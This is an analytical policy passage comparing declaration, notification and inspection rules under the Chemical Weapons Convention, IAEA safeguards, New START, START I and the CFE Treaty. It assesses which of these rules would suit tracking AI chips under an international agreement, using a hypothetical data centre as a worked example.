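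The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Since the 1980s its members have instead exchanged yearly returns, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. These returns are a political commitment made after the treaty took effect, and no organisation verifies them.

| Agreement | What the state reports | When it is due | Who verifies it |
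|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Past activity | Within 90 days after the year ends | OPCW |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Planned Schedule 1 production | At least 90 days before the year begins | OPCW |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Planned activity at Schedule 2 and 3 plants | At least 60 days before the year begins | OPCW |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Later additions to that plan | At least 5 days before the activity | OPCW |
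| IAEA safeguards agreement | Changes in nuclear material | Repeatedly during the year | IAEA |
| Additional Protocol | Sites, research and fuel-cycle plans | Yearly | IAEA |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories, biodefence and vaccine plants | Yearly | Nobody |

### How many states file on time

The OPCW publishes the date each state files its annual declaration. By the 31 March 2026 deadline, 66 states had declared their activities for 2025 and 6 more had reported that they had nothing to declare, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The year before, 69 states with something to declare had met the deadline.

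The punctuality rate for a given year falls as late declarations come in. OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) put the rate for 2024 at 83 per cent, because 69 of the 83 states that had filed by 31 May 2025 had done so on time. Seven more states filed over the following ten months, which brought the total to 90 and lowered the rate to 77 per cent. The rate for 2023 was also 77 per cent, based on the 88 states counted in OPCW (2025), and the rate for 2022 was 80 per cent. All these rates somewhat overstate punctuality, because the OPCW counts a state as punctual if it files at least part of its declaration on time and leaves out states that never file.

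Of the 21 states that filed late for 2024, Belgium, Iraq and Latvia missed the deadline by one day. The median delay was 35 days. Kuwait filed last, on 30 March 2026, one day before its next declaration was due. Several of the late filers, including Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan, had no declared plants and only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals to report.

States are punctual more often with declarations of plans than with declarations of past activity, mainly because the states that file plans have working chemical plants and usually have an experienced office to handle the paperwork. Of the 37 states that declared planned activity for 2026 at Schedule 2 and 3 plants, 95 per cent were on time, and only Belgium and Türkiye were late. For Schedule 1, 88 per cent were on time, with 3 of 24 states late. The same states had similar records for past activity. Three of the 24 were also late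 with their declarations for 2024, and three of the 37 were late with past activity, compared with two for plans.

Filing rates for the Additional Protocol are harder to find because the IAEA normally restricts its detailed yearly report to member states, but a copy covering 2019 was leaked. That year, 113 states submitted declarations under the protocol, about 80 per cent of those with one in force (IAEA, 2020). Another 23 submitted nothing, and 16 of these had never sent a first declaration. The IAEA also recorded significant delays for 18 states, a recurring problem for 10 of them.

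Little had changed since 2012. In that year, 22 states had sent no declaration under the Additional Protocol, and again 16 of these had never sent a first one, according to an earlier leak reported by Goldschmidt. Another 24 had sent only some of the required declarations, and 53 had sent some late. The later report does show some progress. Among states with more than small amounts of nuclear material, the number that failed to provide all their accounting reports had fallen for three years in a row by 2019.

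The chemical and nuclear rates are not quite comparable. The OPCW counts even a one-day delay as late, while the IAEA counts only significant delays but also includes states that file nothing. If both were measured the same way, the rates might be closer together or further apart than 77 and 80 per cent.

A filing rate would mean less for the Biological Weapons Convention. Many members send no return in a given year, and an on-time return may be incomplete without anyone finding out.

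### Whether inspections and penalties explain the differences

States face few consequences for filing their chemical declarations late, yet more than three-quarters of those that file do so on time. The OPCW reminds all members of the deadline each January, asks states that expect difficulties to warn it in advance, publishes the filing dates, and offers help to national offices that need it. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore gave advance warning for the March 2026 deadline.

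In 2025 the OPCW wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but had sent nothing for 2024. It had to ask whether they were late or had stopped those activities, because the Convention does not require a state with nothing to declare to say so. The biological returns include a form on which a state can report that nothing has changed. An AI agreement should require such a form from every party with nothing new to report, so that a missing declaration would always be a breach.

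The IAEA can offer a stronger incentive. If a state has an Additional Protocol and the agency finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activities, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency can then reduce inspections at declared sites. To qualify, a state has to submit all the required information and answer the IAEA's questions. The IAEA had drawn the conclusion for 69 states for 2019, and a later, undated statement from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, puts the number at 75.

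The agency can also refuse to draw any conclusion. Some countries with little nuclear material still have the original small quantities protocol, which suspends their duty to send a first report on all their nuclear material. For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had this older protocol, according to an IAEA news release. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) records that the number of states with the older protocol fell from 32 at the end of 2019 to 13 in June 2025. That is a drop of more than three a year, compared with about two a year between 2013 and 2019. The threat of no conclusion may have helped, though the IAEA had also been pressing these states to change their protocols since 2005.

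Even with these incentives, a group of states has persistently failed to file under the Additional Protocol. Of the 23 that submitted nothing in 2019, 21 had a small quantities protocol of some kind. A quarter of the states with such protocols lacked a responsive contact for safeguards. Some countries had no national authority to collect the information, and about a quarter of all states had laws that did not fully cover safeguards. In 2019 the IAEA began working with 19 states that still owed a first declaration or inventory report. By the time it reported, it had obtained one declaration and one inventory report.

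Lack of staff therefore explains most late and missing reports better than a lack of inspections or penalties does. The work is considerable even for a well-established office. The British authority contacts about 350 organisations each year to compile its chemical declarations, according to the UK government. A small state with no such office can miss a deadline without intending to hide anything.

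Many states ignore the biological returns, which are backed by neither inspectors nor penalties. This seems to support the opposite view, but the returns are also legally voluntary, and members may see little point in filing reports that nobody uses to plan an inspection. A single agreement does not provide enough evidence to separate these explanations.

Inspections probably do more for the accuracy of declarations than for their punctuality. OPCW inspectors compare a plant's activities with its yearly declaration. They give as little as 24 hours' notice at Schedule 1 facilities and up to two weeks at some ordinary chemical plants, according to NACWC, the Malaysian authority for the Convention. An operator who expects an inspection has a reason to get the figures right. But the number of inspections is limited. In March 2026 the UK called for the OPCW to restore its total of 241 industry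 inspections (UK government, *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, 2026).

Inspectors can also find things that a state has never declared. According to the OPCW (2026), more than 100 locations in Syria still awaited a visit in 2026, and at least two that it had already visited might contain items that Syria should have declared. These cases concern Syria's declarations about its weapons programme, not its yearly industry reports, so even a perfect record of filing those reports would not have exposed them.

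Goldschmidt treats late reports as a lesser problem than restrictions on inspectors. North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria had all obstructed access or sampling before the IAEA found them in non-compliance, but Brazil's 180 late reports led to no such finding.

Iran's chemical declarations show that punctual reporting under one agreement is a poor predictor of cooperation under another. Iran sent its declaration for 2024 almost four weeks early. It also met both deadlines for its 2026 plans in autumn 2025, while it was refusing to report to the IAEA on its bombed nuclear sites. It then missed the deadline of 31 March 2026, a month after the United States and Israel attacked again. The OPCW's list does not include a reason. The war may have disrupted the office responsible, or the government may have decided to withhold the information.

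For an AI agreement, the most encouraging entries in the OPCW's lists are those for the United States and China, which met the deadlines for declaring past activity in 2025 and 2026 and all their plans for 2026. Both also have the staff to report on AI chips, and an agreement between a few large states would avoid most of the administrative problems that the IAEA faces. The remaining risk is deliberate delay, which reminders and training would not prevent.

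### Which AI information suits a yearly update

A yearly update works for information that changes slowly or that inspectors don't need right away. A data center's layout changes slowly because its buildings take months to put up, so a state could submit a site plan each year and report large extensions under the rule on early notice.

Ownership is also fairly stable. A yearly list of owners and operators would be enough for most sites if the agreement also required transfer notices. Without them, a company could buy a data center in January and control it for more than a year before its name appeared in a declaration.

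Declaring plans once a year works well, as long as the agreement copies the Convention's rule on additions. At the hypothetical Eastbank site, the owner decided to build over a year before the first chips arrived, so a plan due 60 days before the start of year 2 would include all five monthly deliveries. Inspectors would have about four months' notice of the first delivery, in March. If the owner then found another 10,000 chips for sale in May, the state would have to add them to the plan at least five days before they arrived.

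But the verification body should keep plans separate from the register and add chips only when the state confirms their arrival. If Eastbank's July delivery slipped to September, a register based on the plan would list 20,000 chips that were still at the factory. An inspector who visited in August and found only 80,000 chips would not know whether the other 20,000 were late or had gone to a secret site.

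Chip counts at a growing site change too quickly for a yearly update. If Eastbank followed the Convention's timetable for past activity, its first declaration to include the chips would be due on 31 March of year 3, thirteen months after the first of them arrived. Compared with a report on 31 December, the extra 90 days with all 100,000 chips running would add:

100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours

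Adding the 585 million undeclared chip-hours calculated earlier would bring the total to about 801 million, all of it legal. The OPCW can tolerate a similar delay partly because it has already seen the plan, and partly because a chemical plant's output tends to vary around a fixed capacity, whereas a data center can go from empty to full within one reporting year.

Suppose Eastbank is full and its technicians replace 300 failed chips a month. The total would hardly change, so a yearly count would stay accurate, but by the end of the year 3,600 serial numbers in the register would be wrong. An inspector who checked 100 chips at random would expect three or four mismatches from routine repairs alone, and might overlook a few chips that somebody had swapped for another reason. With quarterly updates, the inspector would expect at most about one mismatch from repairs.

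The yearly plan could determine how often each site has to report. A site that expected to gain or lose more than, say, 2,000 chips in the coming year would report its count every quarter or after each delivery, while a stable site could update its total once a year. This would spare operators some paperwork and let the verification body focus on the sites where its information goes out of date fastest. A state could try to stay on the slower schedule by understating its plans, but it would have to amend them once the first large delivery arrived.

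The Convention's three-year rule would also be useful. Suppose an agreement covered sites with at least 1,000 AI chips, and an owner moved chips out of a site until 900 remained. If the state had to keep declaring the site for three more years, inspectors could still visit and ask where the other chips had gone. A rule based only on the current count would drop the site from the declaration while its chips were being moved.

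Shorter reporting periods also make lateness more serious. In the OPCW's figures for 2024, the median delay among late states was 35 days, which is about a tenth of a yearly cycle but more than a third of a 90-day one. The OPCW can wait two months before asking why a declaration is missing, but an AI agreement with quarterly counts would need to require a first query within days. It would also need to give inspectors the right to visit the site if no count arrived soon afterwards.

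## Data exchanges and movement notices under START, New START and the CFE Treaty

Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026, each side gave the other a full database every six months and reported most changes to it within five days. This kept the record far more current than the yearly chemical declarations do. The exchange worked for twelve years, until Russia stopped sending data in 2023 and the United States followed. The treaty's methods for tracking individual items would suit AI chips in many ways. But the two governments reported on at most 1,600 launchers and bombers, which they owned and satellites could often see. AI chips number in the millions, belong mostly to companies and travel as ordinary freight.

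### A full database and a stream of corrections

New START covered heavy bombers, submarine-launched missiles and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which launch from silos or vehicles on land. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. The US government explained the reporting rules to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Each side had to submit a baseline declaration within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force. It then had to replace the whole database within 30 days of the end of each six-month period.

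Between these updates, the parties corrected the database by notifying each other of individual changes. If a missile moved to another base, or a crew took it out of its silo for maintenance, the owner had five days to report the change, with the type, location, date and identifier. But changes in warhead numbers could wait for the next full update, so a warhead figure could be about seven months out of date before it was corrected.

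The two governments sent each other the messages through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that handle such notices. The standard formats, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published, contain several simple checks. Each side numbered its messages in order through the year, so a gap revealed a missing message. A reference field linked each message to earlier ones about the same items.

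A notice of a change also had to give the new total. If American officials had 40 missiles on file for a Russian base and a notice reported that one had been removed, leaving 38, they would know at once that the two sides' records differed. Russia would then have to answer their request for clarification.

The same format has space for two changes, so a sender could subtract a missile from one facility and add it to another in a single message. A similar format for chips that move within one country would ensure that both sites' records change together.

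### One missile from factory to elimination

Each side had to mark every missile and bomber with a unique identifier made up of letters and numbers. Each could choose its own way of marking them, and the United States planned to use the tail numbers already on its bombers. Neither side could change an identifier after reporting it.

The table follows a solid-fuelled ICBM from the factory to a silo and then to its elimination.

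| Event | Message due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The missile leaves the factory | Type, identifier, factory and date of exit | At least 48 hours before |
| It arrives at a base | Change in the number of non-deployed missiles there | Within 5 days |
| A crew loads it into a silo | Change of status to deployed | Within 5 days |
| A crew removes it for maintenance | Change of status to non-deployed | Within 5 days |
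| Its owner plans to eliminate it this year | Yearly plan, with numbers and types | Within the first 20 days of the year |
| Its owner schedules the elimination | Intent to eliminate, with identifier and place | At least 30 days before work starts |
| Work starts | Start date and procedure | Within 5 days |
| Work finishes | Completion date | Within 5 days |

A missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory, and from then on it had to be listed in every six-monthly database. The 48 hours' notice before it left gave the other side time to watch the factory by satellite and confirm the departure. The notice requirement applied only to solid-fuelled missiles.

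An owner could also eliminate a missile by launching it in a test or firing its motor on a test stand. It then had five days to report the elimination. The United States eliminated six Minuteman III ICBMs in 2024. It launched three in tests, fired the motors of two on test stands and put only one through the treaty's own procedures, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

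Taking a missile out of service did not remove it from the count under START I, the treaty that New START replaced. A state that retired a whole type of missile had to keep reporting how many it had left and where they were, every three months for mobile ICBMs and every six months for other missiles. A similar rule would suit retired AI chips that still work.

### Checking the database on site

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, of which up to eight could be at places such as storage sites, repair shops and former bases. The inspecting side announced its team at least 32 hours before it landed, but did not name the site. The team normally did that within four hours of landing. Within an hour of being told, the host had to stop removing missiles, mobile launchers and any container large enough to hold one, which left it very little time to hide anything.

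Suppose the database listed missile 1047 in one silo and showed the next silo as empty. The inspectors could use a satellite receiver to check the first silo's position against the coordinates in the database. They could read the missile's identifier, and each inspector could look at its covered warheads for up to 15 minutes to count them. On the same visit, they could ask the host to open one launcher it had declared empty. If they found a missile inside, they could count its warheads too.

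The five-day rule made a wrong entry much harder to excuse. If a missile was at the base but missing from the database, it had either arrived in the last five days or the host had broken the rule. With yearly reports, as at the hypothetical Eastbank site, the host could claim for months that an unlisted item had only recently arrived. The five-day rule did not cover warheads. When inspectors arrived, the host told them how many warheads each missile at the base carried. It also had to supply an updated site diagram if it had built or demolished relevant structures. An AI agreement could likewise require an operator to give inspectors a current chip count when they arrive, whatever the date of the last declaration.

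The identifier check was weaker for a missile in a silo, because inspectors could not see the number on the missile itself. The owner repeated the number on or near the launcher, and inspectors read this copy from a place the host chose, so a correct label did not prove that the right missile was in the silo.

Ten years after the signing, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. They had used practically every inspection available, since nine years at the maximum rate would come to 324. The notifications averaged about six a day, and the total passed 25,000 before the exchange ended.

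### START I's rules for mobile missiles

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, also required a full update every six months and notice of most changes within five days. But it was much stricter about missiles on trucks and trains because, unlike silos, mobile launchers can move between satellite passes. It required unique identifiers only for ICBMs built for mobile launchers, as the U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* sets out.

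The treaty's *Protocol on Notifications* required at least 24 hours' notice before a mobile launcher and its missile moved to a new location, and confirmation within 48 hours of arrival. If a road-mobile launcher left its usual deployment area, the confirmation had to give its position at least once for every four days of the journey. For missiles on trains, the owner also had to report routine trips, because no more than half of the launchers could be out at once. The other side could ask the owner to display mobile launchers in the open so that satellites could count them.

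A side that moved a missile between facilities, whether or not it was a mobile missile, had to give notice within 48 hours of its arrival. The notice listed both facilities, the dates of departure and arrival, and the means of transport. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, such notices helped each side understand what its satellites detected and prepare inspections.

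START I also required a state to report most new facilities at least 30 days before they came into use, and a new missile factory at least 90 days before the first missile left it. The 90 days gave the other side time to prepare for permanent monitoring at the factory's gates.

Notice of a new silo was due within five days of the start of excavation. The IAEA's modified Code 3.1 would require earlier notice, but satellites can help to date an excavation.

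These rules produced a lot of paperwork: the numbered list of notice types in the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* runs past 150. The negotiators of New START wanted a simpler and cheaper system, so they folded most transit notices into the general five-day rule, but they also extended unique identifiers to every missile and bomber. Each side therefore learned of movements a little later but could identify every item reported, which was probably a good trade for weapons that seldom moved.

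### The CFE Treaty's 10 per cent rule

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Because many states had to report tens of thousands of these weapons, the negotiators chose to track the holdings of military units rather than require a notice for each tank.

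Under the CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, states exchanged full figures every 15 December for the numbers and types of equipment in each unit. The figures were for the following 1 January, so they were technically a two-week forecast. During the year, a state had to report within five days any change of 10 per cent or more in a unit's holdings in any category since the last exchange. It also had to give 42 days' notice of permanent changes to the structure of its forces.

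A percentage threshold saves work, but it lets small changes add up. A brigade with 50 tanks could gain four without triggering a notice. If 40 such brigades did so, the state would have 160 more tanks that it did not have to report until December.

For AI chips, the 10 per cent threshold would be too high at large sites. Once Eastbank had 100,000 chips, its owner could add 9,999 without a notice, which would be enough to matter for an agreement on large training runs. A better trigger might be 10 per cent or 1,000 chips, whichever is smaller. The owner would then have to give notice of an addition of 1,000 chips, but could still leave Eastbank's 300 routine replacements a month for the periodic update.

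The CFE protocol also required a state that had withdrawn all its listed equipment from a declared site to keep reporting the location for three years if its armed forces still used it. New START had a stricter rule that kept eliminated facilities in the database and open to inspection. Either rule would help with a data center whose owner claims to have moved all the chips out.

### How the exchanges ended

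New START's inspections stopped three years before its notices did. Both sides paused inspections in early 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to accept an American inspection, so the total stayed at 328. During those three years, the two sides kept exchanging notices and databases but did not check them on site.

Russia then announced that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending notices on 28 February 2023. The next full database was due on 30 March. After confirming that Russia would not send one, the United States withheld its own, and on 1 June it stopped most of its notices. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called Russia's suspension legally invalid, much as the IAEA did with Iran's. It described the American response as countermeasures, which international law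 permits to bring another state back into compliance. Countermeasures must be proportionate and reversible, and the United States offered to resume the exchange if Russia did.

The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The last full data exchange was in September 2022, and Russia did not resume the exchanges. Russia has since left the CFE Treaty too.

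The American countermeasures show the weakness of enforcing a reporting duty by withholding reports. The IAEA could not have responded to Iran this way, because it owes Iran no declarations. The United States could, but the threat of losing American data did not persuade Russia to return to compliance. Once both sides withheld data, each government also had less information about the other. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same problem if its only penalty for a missing declaration were withholding another.

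Some notices continued because they had a separate legal basis. The United States kept notifying Russia of missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major bomber exercises under a 1989 agreement. This suggests that the AI incident channel announced by the United States and China should stay legally separate from any future exchange of chip registers. Each government could then still warn the other of an accident if that exchange collapsed.

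START I also let a state suspend most of its notices during an operational dispersal, in which it moves its forces out of their bases in a crisis to make them harder to destroy. It still had to report missile launches and any eliminations in progress. This allowed a threatened state to protect its missiles without breaking the treaty. The case for such a pause is weaker for AI data centers, which cannot move. A crisis clause could reasonably cover the routes of chip shipments, but it would do little to protect buildings whose locations the other side already knows.

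### Applying these rules to AI chips

New START's five-day deadline would work well for large deliveries of chips. It is shorter than the 14 days that a 2025 draft AI agreement would allow for transfers. With five deliveries of 20,000 chips at Eastbank, the undeclared chip-hours would be at most:

5 × 20,000 × 24 × 5 = 12 million

The corresponding figure under a 14-day rule is 34 million.

The message formats would need to change because they allow each side only 9,999 messages a year and 999 items in a standard entry. A single delivery to Eastbank would be too large for one entry. If technicians reported each failed chip separately, three sites of Eastbank's size would send 10,800 messages a year, which exceeds the annual limit. This is easy to solve, since one notice can cover a whole delivery, with the identifiers in an attached file. Software could compile much of the notice automatically.

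Unique identifiers would be even more useful for chips than for missiles, because inspectors could check a large site from a small sample. Suppose Eastbank declared 100,000 chips but had another 10,000 mixed in with them. Without identifiers, an inspector would have to count nearly everything to find the surplus. With identifiers, the inspector could pick 50 chips at random and look them up in the register. The probability that all 50 came from the declared chips is:

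(100,000 / 110,000)^50 ≈ 0.009

The inspector would therefore have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one unlisted chip, and would expect to find four or five. If the register was no more than three months old, routine repairs would account for at most about one.

However, the sample has to include every room where chips might be, and the inspector has to be able to read the identifiers. H100s usually sit out of sight, eight to a server. New START dealt with missiles in canisters by repeating the identifier on the outside, and an operator could label its servers the same way. But a chip inside a labelled server is much easier to swap than a missile in a silo, so inspectors would need to open some servers or have a reliable way to read the chips' identifiers electronically.

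Satellites would be much less help with chips. The 48 hours' notice before a missile left its factory was useful because satellites could observe it leaving. A truck carrying AI chips looks like any other truck, so advance notice would be of little use without an inspector or a camera at the factory gate. The permanent monitoring of missile factories under START I is a closer model. Few companies make advanced chips, which should make their factories easier to monitor, but many of these factories are outside the countries that would declare the chips. The first notice about a chip might therefore have to come from a state that had not joined the agreement.

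Private ownership of chips would slow the reports down. The American and Russian armed forces already knew where their own missiles were, but a government may learn of a chip delivery only when the owner reports it. To meet a five-day deadline, the government might have to require companies to report within two days, leaving itself three days to check and send the notice.

The first declaration would probably contain many errors for the same reason. CFE Treaty states had 90 days after signing to correct their first figures, and the corrected figures then counted as the originals. An AI agreement could allow a similar period, as long as inspectors could compare the two versions. Otherwise a state could leave out a large site at first and add it only if another state seemed to have found it.

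If the exchange collapsed, a chip register would go out of date much faster than a missile database. Missiles can stay in service for decades, so the September 2022 database probably remained a fair guide to Russia's forces for some time, even though Russia was replacing many of its older missiles. If Eastbank's state had stopped reporting in February of year 2, the last register would still have listed the building as empty in July, when it held 100,000 chips.

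## Advance notice of chemical and nuclear shipments

A missile that the United States or Russia moved under New START still belonged to the same government afterward, but an export involves two governments, and each can leave the other to report it. Both governments must give notice of shipments of the most dangerous chemicals and of nuclear material. For common industrial chemicals, they report only yearly totals, and the two governments' figures disagree for most of the larger totals. AI chips are traded much like common industrial chemicals, but keeping a chip register accurate would require rules closer to those for nuclear material.

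### A nerve agent sent between two laboratories

Suppose a laboratory in one member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention plans to send two grams of a nerve agent on 1 June to a laboratory in another member state, which will use it to test gas masks. The treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires both governments to notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead, by 2 May, because nerve agents are in Schedule 1.

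This duty covers any quantity at any concentration, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022). The rules are therefore stricter for transfers than for production. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research does not have to be declared, but if it sends even one milligram of most of these chemicals abroad, the sending and receiving governments must both give a month's notice.

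Because both governments must give notice, the OPCW can compare their accounts while the sender still has the chemical. If only the exporting government has written, there is time to find out whether the buyer is an impostor or just forgot to tell its own government. But the transfer rules do not provide for anyone to inspect the parcel, so the OPCW relies on the two governments for information about its contents.

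Companies must give notice earlier than governments. An American importer must notify the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 45 days before a shipment, according to BIS's *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals*. In this example the deadline is 17 April, which leaves the US government 15 days to prepare its own notice.

A country that receives a Schedule 1 chemical may not pass it on to a third state. Without this ban, an exporter could approve a sale to a reliable buyer and have no say in where the chemical went next. Members may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. Imports also count towards the one tonne that a state may acquire in a year, so a state cannot get around the limit by importing more.

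Each state reports the quantity, recipient and purpose of every transfer by 31 March of the next year. This report is needed because an advance notice describes only a planned transfer. The OPCW lists transfers cancelled or postponed to the next year among the common problems with Schedule 1 notices.

### Why the 30-day rule failed for saxitoxin

Saxitoxin is a poison produced by algae. It builds up in shellfish and can kill people who eat them. Food laboratories need tiny amounts of the pure toxin to calibrate their tests, but it is in Schedule 1. The US Army investigated it as a weapon in the 1950s, and the Convention's negotiators apparently wanted to cover the form the army had used, according to the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014). Some negotiators thought it belonged in Schedule 2.

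Before the Convention, a food laboratory could get new supplies of saxitoxin within days. Under the 30-day rule it could wait six or eight weeks, according to the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998). Nobody could predict when toxic algae would bloom, so a laboratory could not know a month ahead that it would need more. More than 30 countries had monitoring programmes, and there was then no substitute for saxitoxin in the tests. Countries that could not purify their own radioactively labelled saxitoxin could no longer get it for research, and some work on antidotes stopped.

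The amounts were very small, and one supplier shipped saxitoxin in units of 360 micrograms. Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement saying that the notice period put lives at risk and that transfers of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent research and health needs.

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records that the members' change to the rule took effect on 31 October 1999, about two and a half years after the treaty did. The two governments may now give notice as late as the time of the transfer if it involves 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes. This is narrower than what the scientists had asked for, because saxitoxin for other research still needs 30 days' notice.

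The exception shortened the lead time but kept the notices, so it is hard to abuse. Five milligrams can kill, since people have died after swallowing as little as half a milligram. But anyone who wanted to collect one gram this way would need 200 shipments, and two governments would have to report each one.

### Yearly totals for more common chemicals

The rules are looser for chemicals with more civilian uses. The table combines the treaty's rules with a US government summary in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. An end-use certificate is a written assurance about what the buyer will do with the chemical.

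| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a shipment between members | 30 days, from both states | None | None |
| Trade with non-members | Banned | Banned since the end of April 2000 | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Report afterwards | Every transfer | Yearly totals for each country | Yearly totals for each country |

A month's wait before each shipment of nerve agent inconveniences a handful of laboratories, but the same wait for every shipment of an industrial chemical, most of which go to ordinary factories, would disrupt whole industries.

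The drawback of the looser rules is that the two sides' records often do not match. For 2019, members declared 1,603 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between them, each a yearly total for one chemical and one pair of countries. Of the 817 above the declaration thresholds, 581 (71 per cent) did not match, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). The mismatches involved 92 countries.

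If two states declare different amounts for the same transfer, the OPCW counts this as a discrepancy only if the difference is larger than the threshold for that chemical. In an OPCW example, one state declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the other declares that it imported 20. The 35-tonne difference is a discrepancy because the threshold is 30 tonnes.

Some of the confusion arose because the members had no agreed meaning for "import" and "export" until December 2008. They then adopted voluntary guidelines that define both as physical movement between countries, excluding transit. This shared definition did not solve the problem, which was still present in the 2019 figures. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter and importer can still count it in different years. Smuggling could also produce a mismatch, and the OPCW cannot tell from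 a yearly total which shipment to ask about.

### Reactor fuel sent abroad

Nuclear material also moves in large commercial quantities, but states report individual shipments of it. The notice rules apply above one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. The formula is in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for safeguards agreements under the NPT. For plutonium, the number of effective kilograms is simply the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

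625 kg × 0.04² = 1 effective kilogram

| Material | Weight equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90 per cent | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4 per cent | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium or thorium | 20 tonnes |

Suppose a fuel factory plans to send 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent to a reactor in another country. That is 32 effective kilograms, well above the trigger. The factory could not avoid giving notice by sending the fuel in 40 small loads, because shipments to the same state within three months count together.

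The exporting state must notify the IAEA once the contract is settled, normally at least two weeks before the factory starts packing the fuel for shipping. The deadline depends on packing rather than departure because inspectors need to see the fuel before it goes into containers. The notice gives the quantity and composition of the fuel, its destination, the place and date of packing, and the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival.

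Inspectors can then visit the factory, identify and measure the fuel, and put seals on it. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, they must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting. If someone opened the container on the way to replace the fuel, the broken seal would reveal it. But the IAEA is not allowed to delay the shipment, so if no inspector is free that fortnight, the fuel leaves unchecked.

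The two states must agree on when or where responsibility for the fuel passes from exporter to importer. They might choose the port where the ship unloads, but the handover can be no later than the fuel's arrival at its destination. If a container goes missing before the agreed point, the exporter is responsible for it. A country does not become responsible just because the fuel crosses its territory or travels on a ship flying its flag. The IAEA confirms that transit states have no duty to report.

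Without an agreed point, each government could blame the other for a loss during the journey. Almost 55 per cent of the thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material reported to the IAEA since 1993 happened during transport, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. Either state must send the IAEA a special report if it thinks fuel has gone missing or if the journey is badly delayed.

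The importing state must notify the IAEA as early as possible, and no later than the day it takes responsibility for the fuel. It reports where the fuel will arrive and when the reactor's staff will unpack it, so inspectors can be there to check the seals and contents. Afterwards, both states record the transfer in their regular accounting reports. If the fuel is going to a nuclear-weapon state where it will not be under safeguards, the exporter must arrange for that state to confirm receipt within three months.

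### Matching the two ends of a shipment

The IAEA compares reports of shipments with reports of receipts, a process called transit matching. It receives about 500,000 reports of domestic and foreign transfers a year. Its software automatically matches about 95 per cent of the domestic ones but only 25 per cent of the foreign ones, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016). Staff work on the rest by hand, and some cases stay open for years or decades.

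Transfer records can fail to match even when no material is missing. The buyer may have weighed the uranium again and reported a slightly different figure, or given the batch a new name. Nuclear-weapon states report some transfers voluntarily, so one side may send a report and the other may not. Gilligan and colleagues recommend that the receiving state first repeat the shipper's figures, and the batch name if possible, then send a correction. The two records would match, and any real difference would appear separately.

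They also describe a training exercise in which a state reports an export and learns two weeks later that the ship broke down and returned. This is another reason to add chips to a register only once a state has confirmed their arrival.

### Which rules suit AI chips

The trade in AI chips resembles the trade in Schedule 3 chemicals more than the trade in Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals. Manufacturers sell AI chips in large commercial quantities, distributors resell them, and most buyers want them for ordinary business. Schedule 1 is a poor comparison because laboratories exchange only a few parcels of those chemicals. There is a reasonable case for Schedule 2, because AI chips are specialised products that few companies make. But how much delay is workable depends more on the number of shipments and buyers, and chips are closer to Schedule 3 in both.

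Schedule 3's reporting rule would still be a poor choice for chips. Suppose one country reports exporting 60,000 chips to another in a year, and the second reports importing 45,000. The verification body might not learn of the gap until 15 months after the first shipment, and it would not know which delivery to investigate. The 15,000 missing chips would be enough for a large training run.

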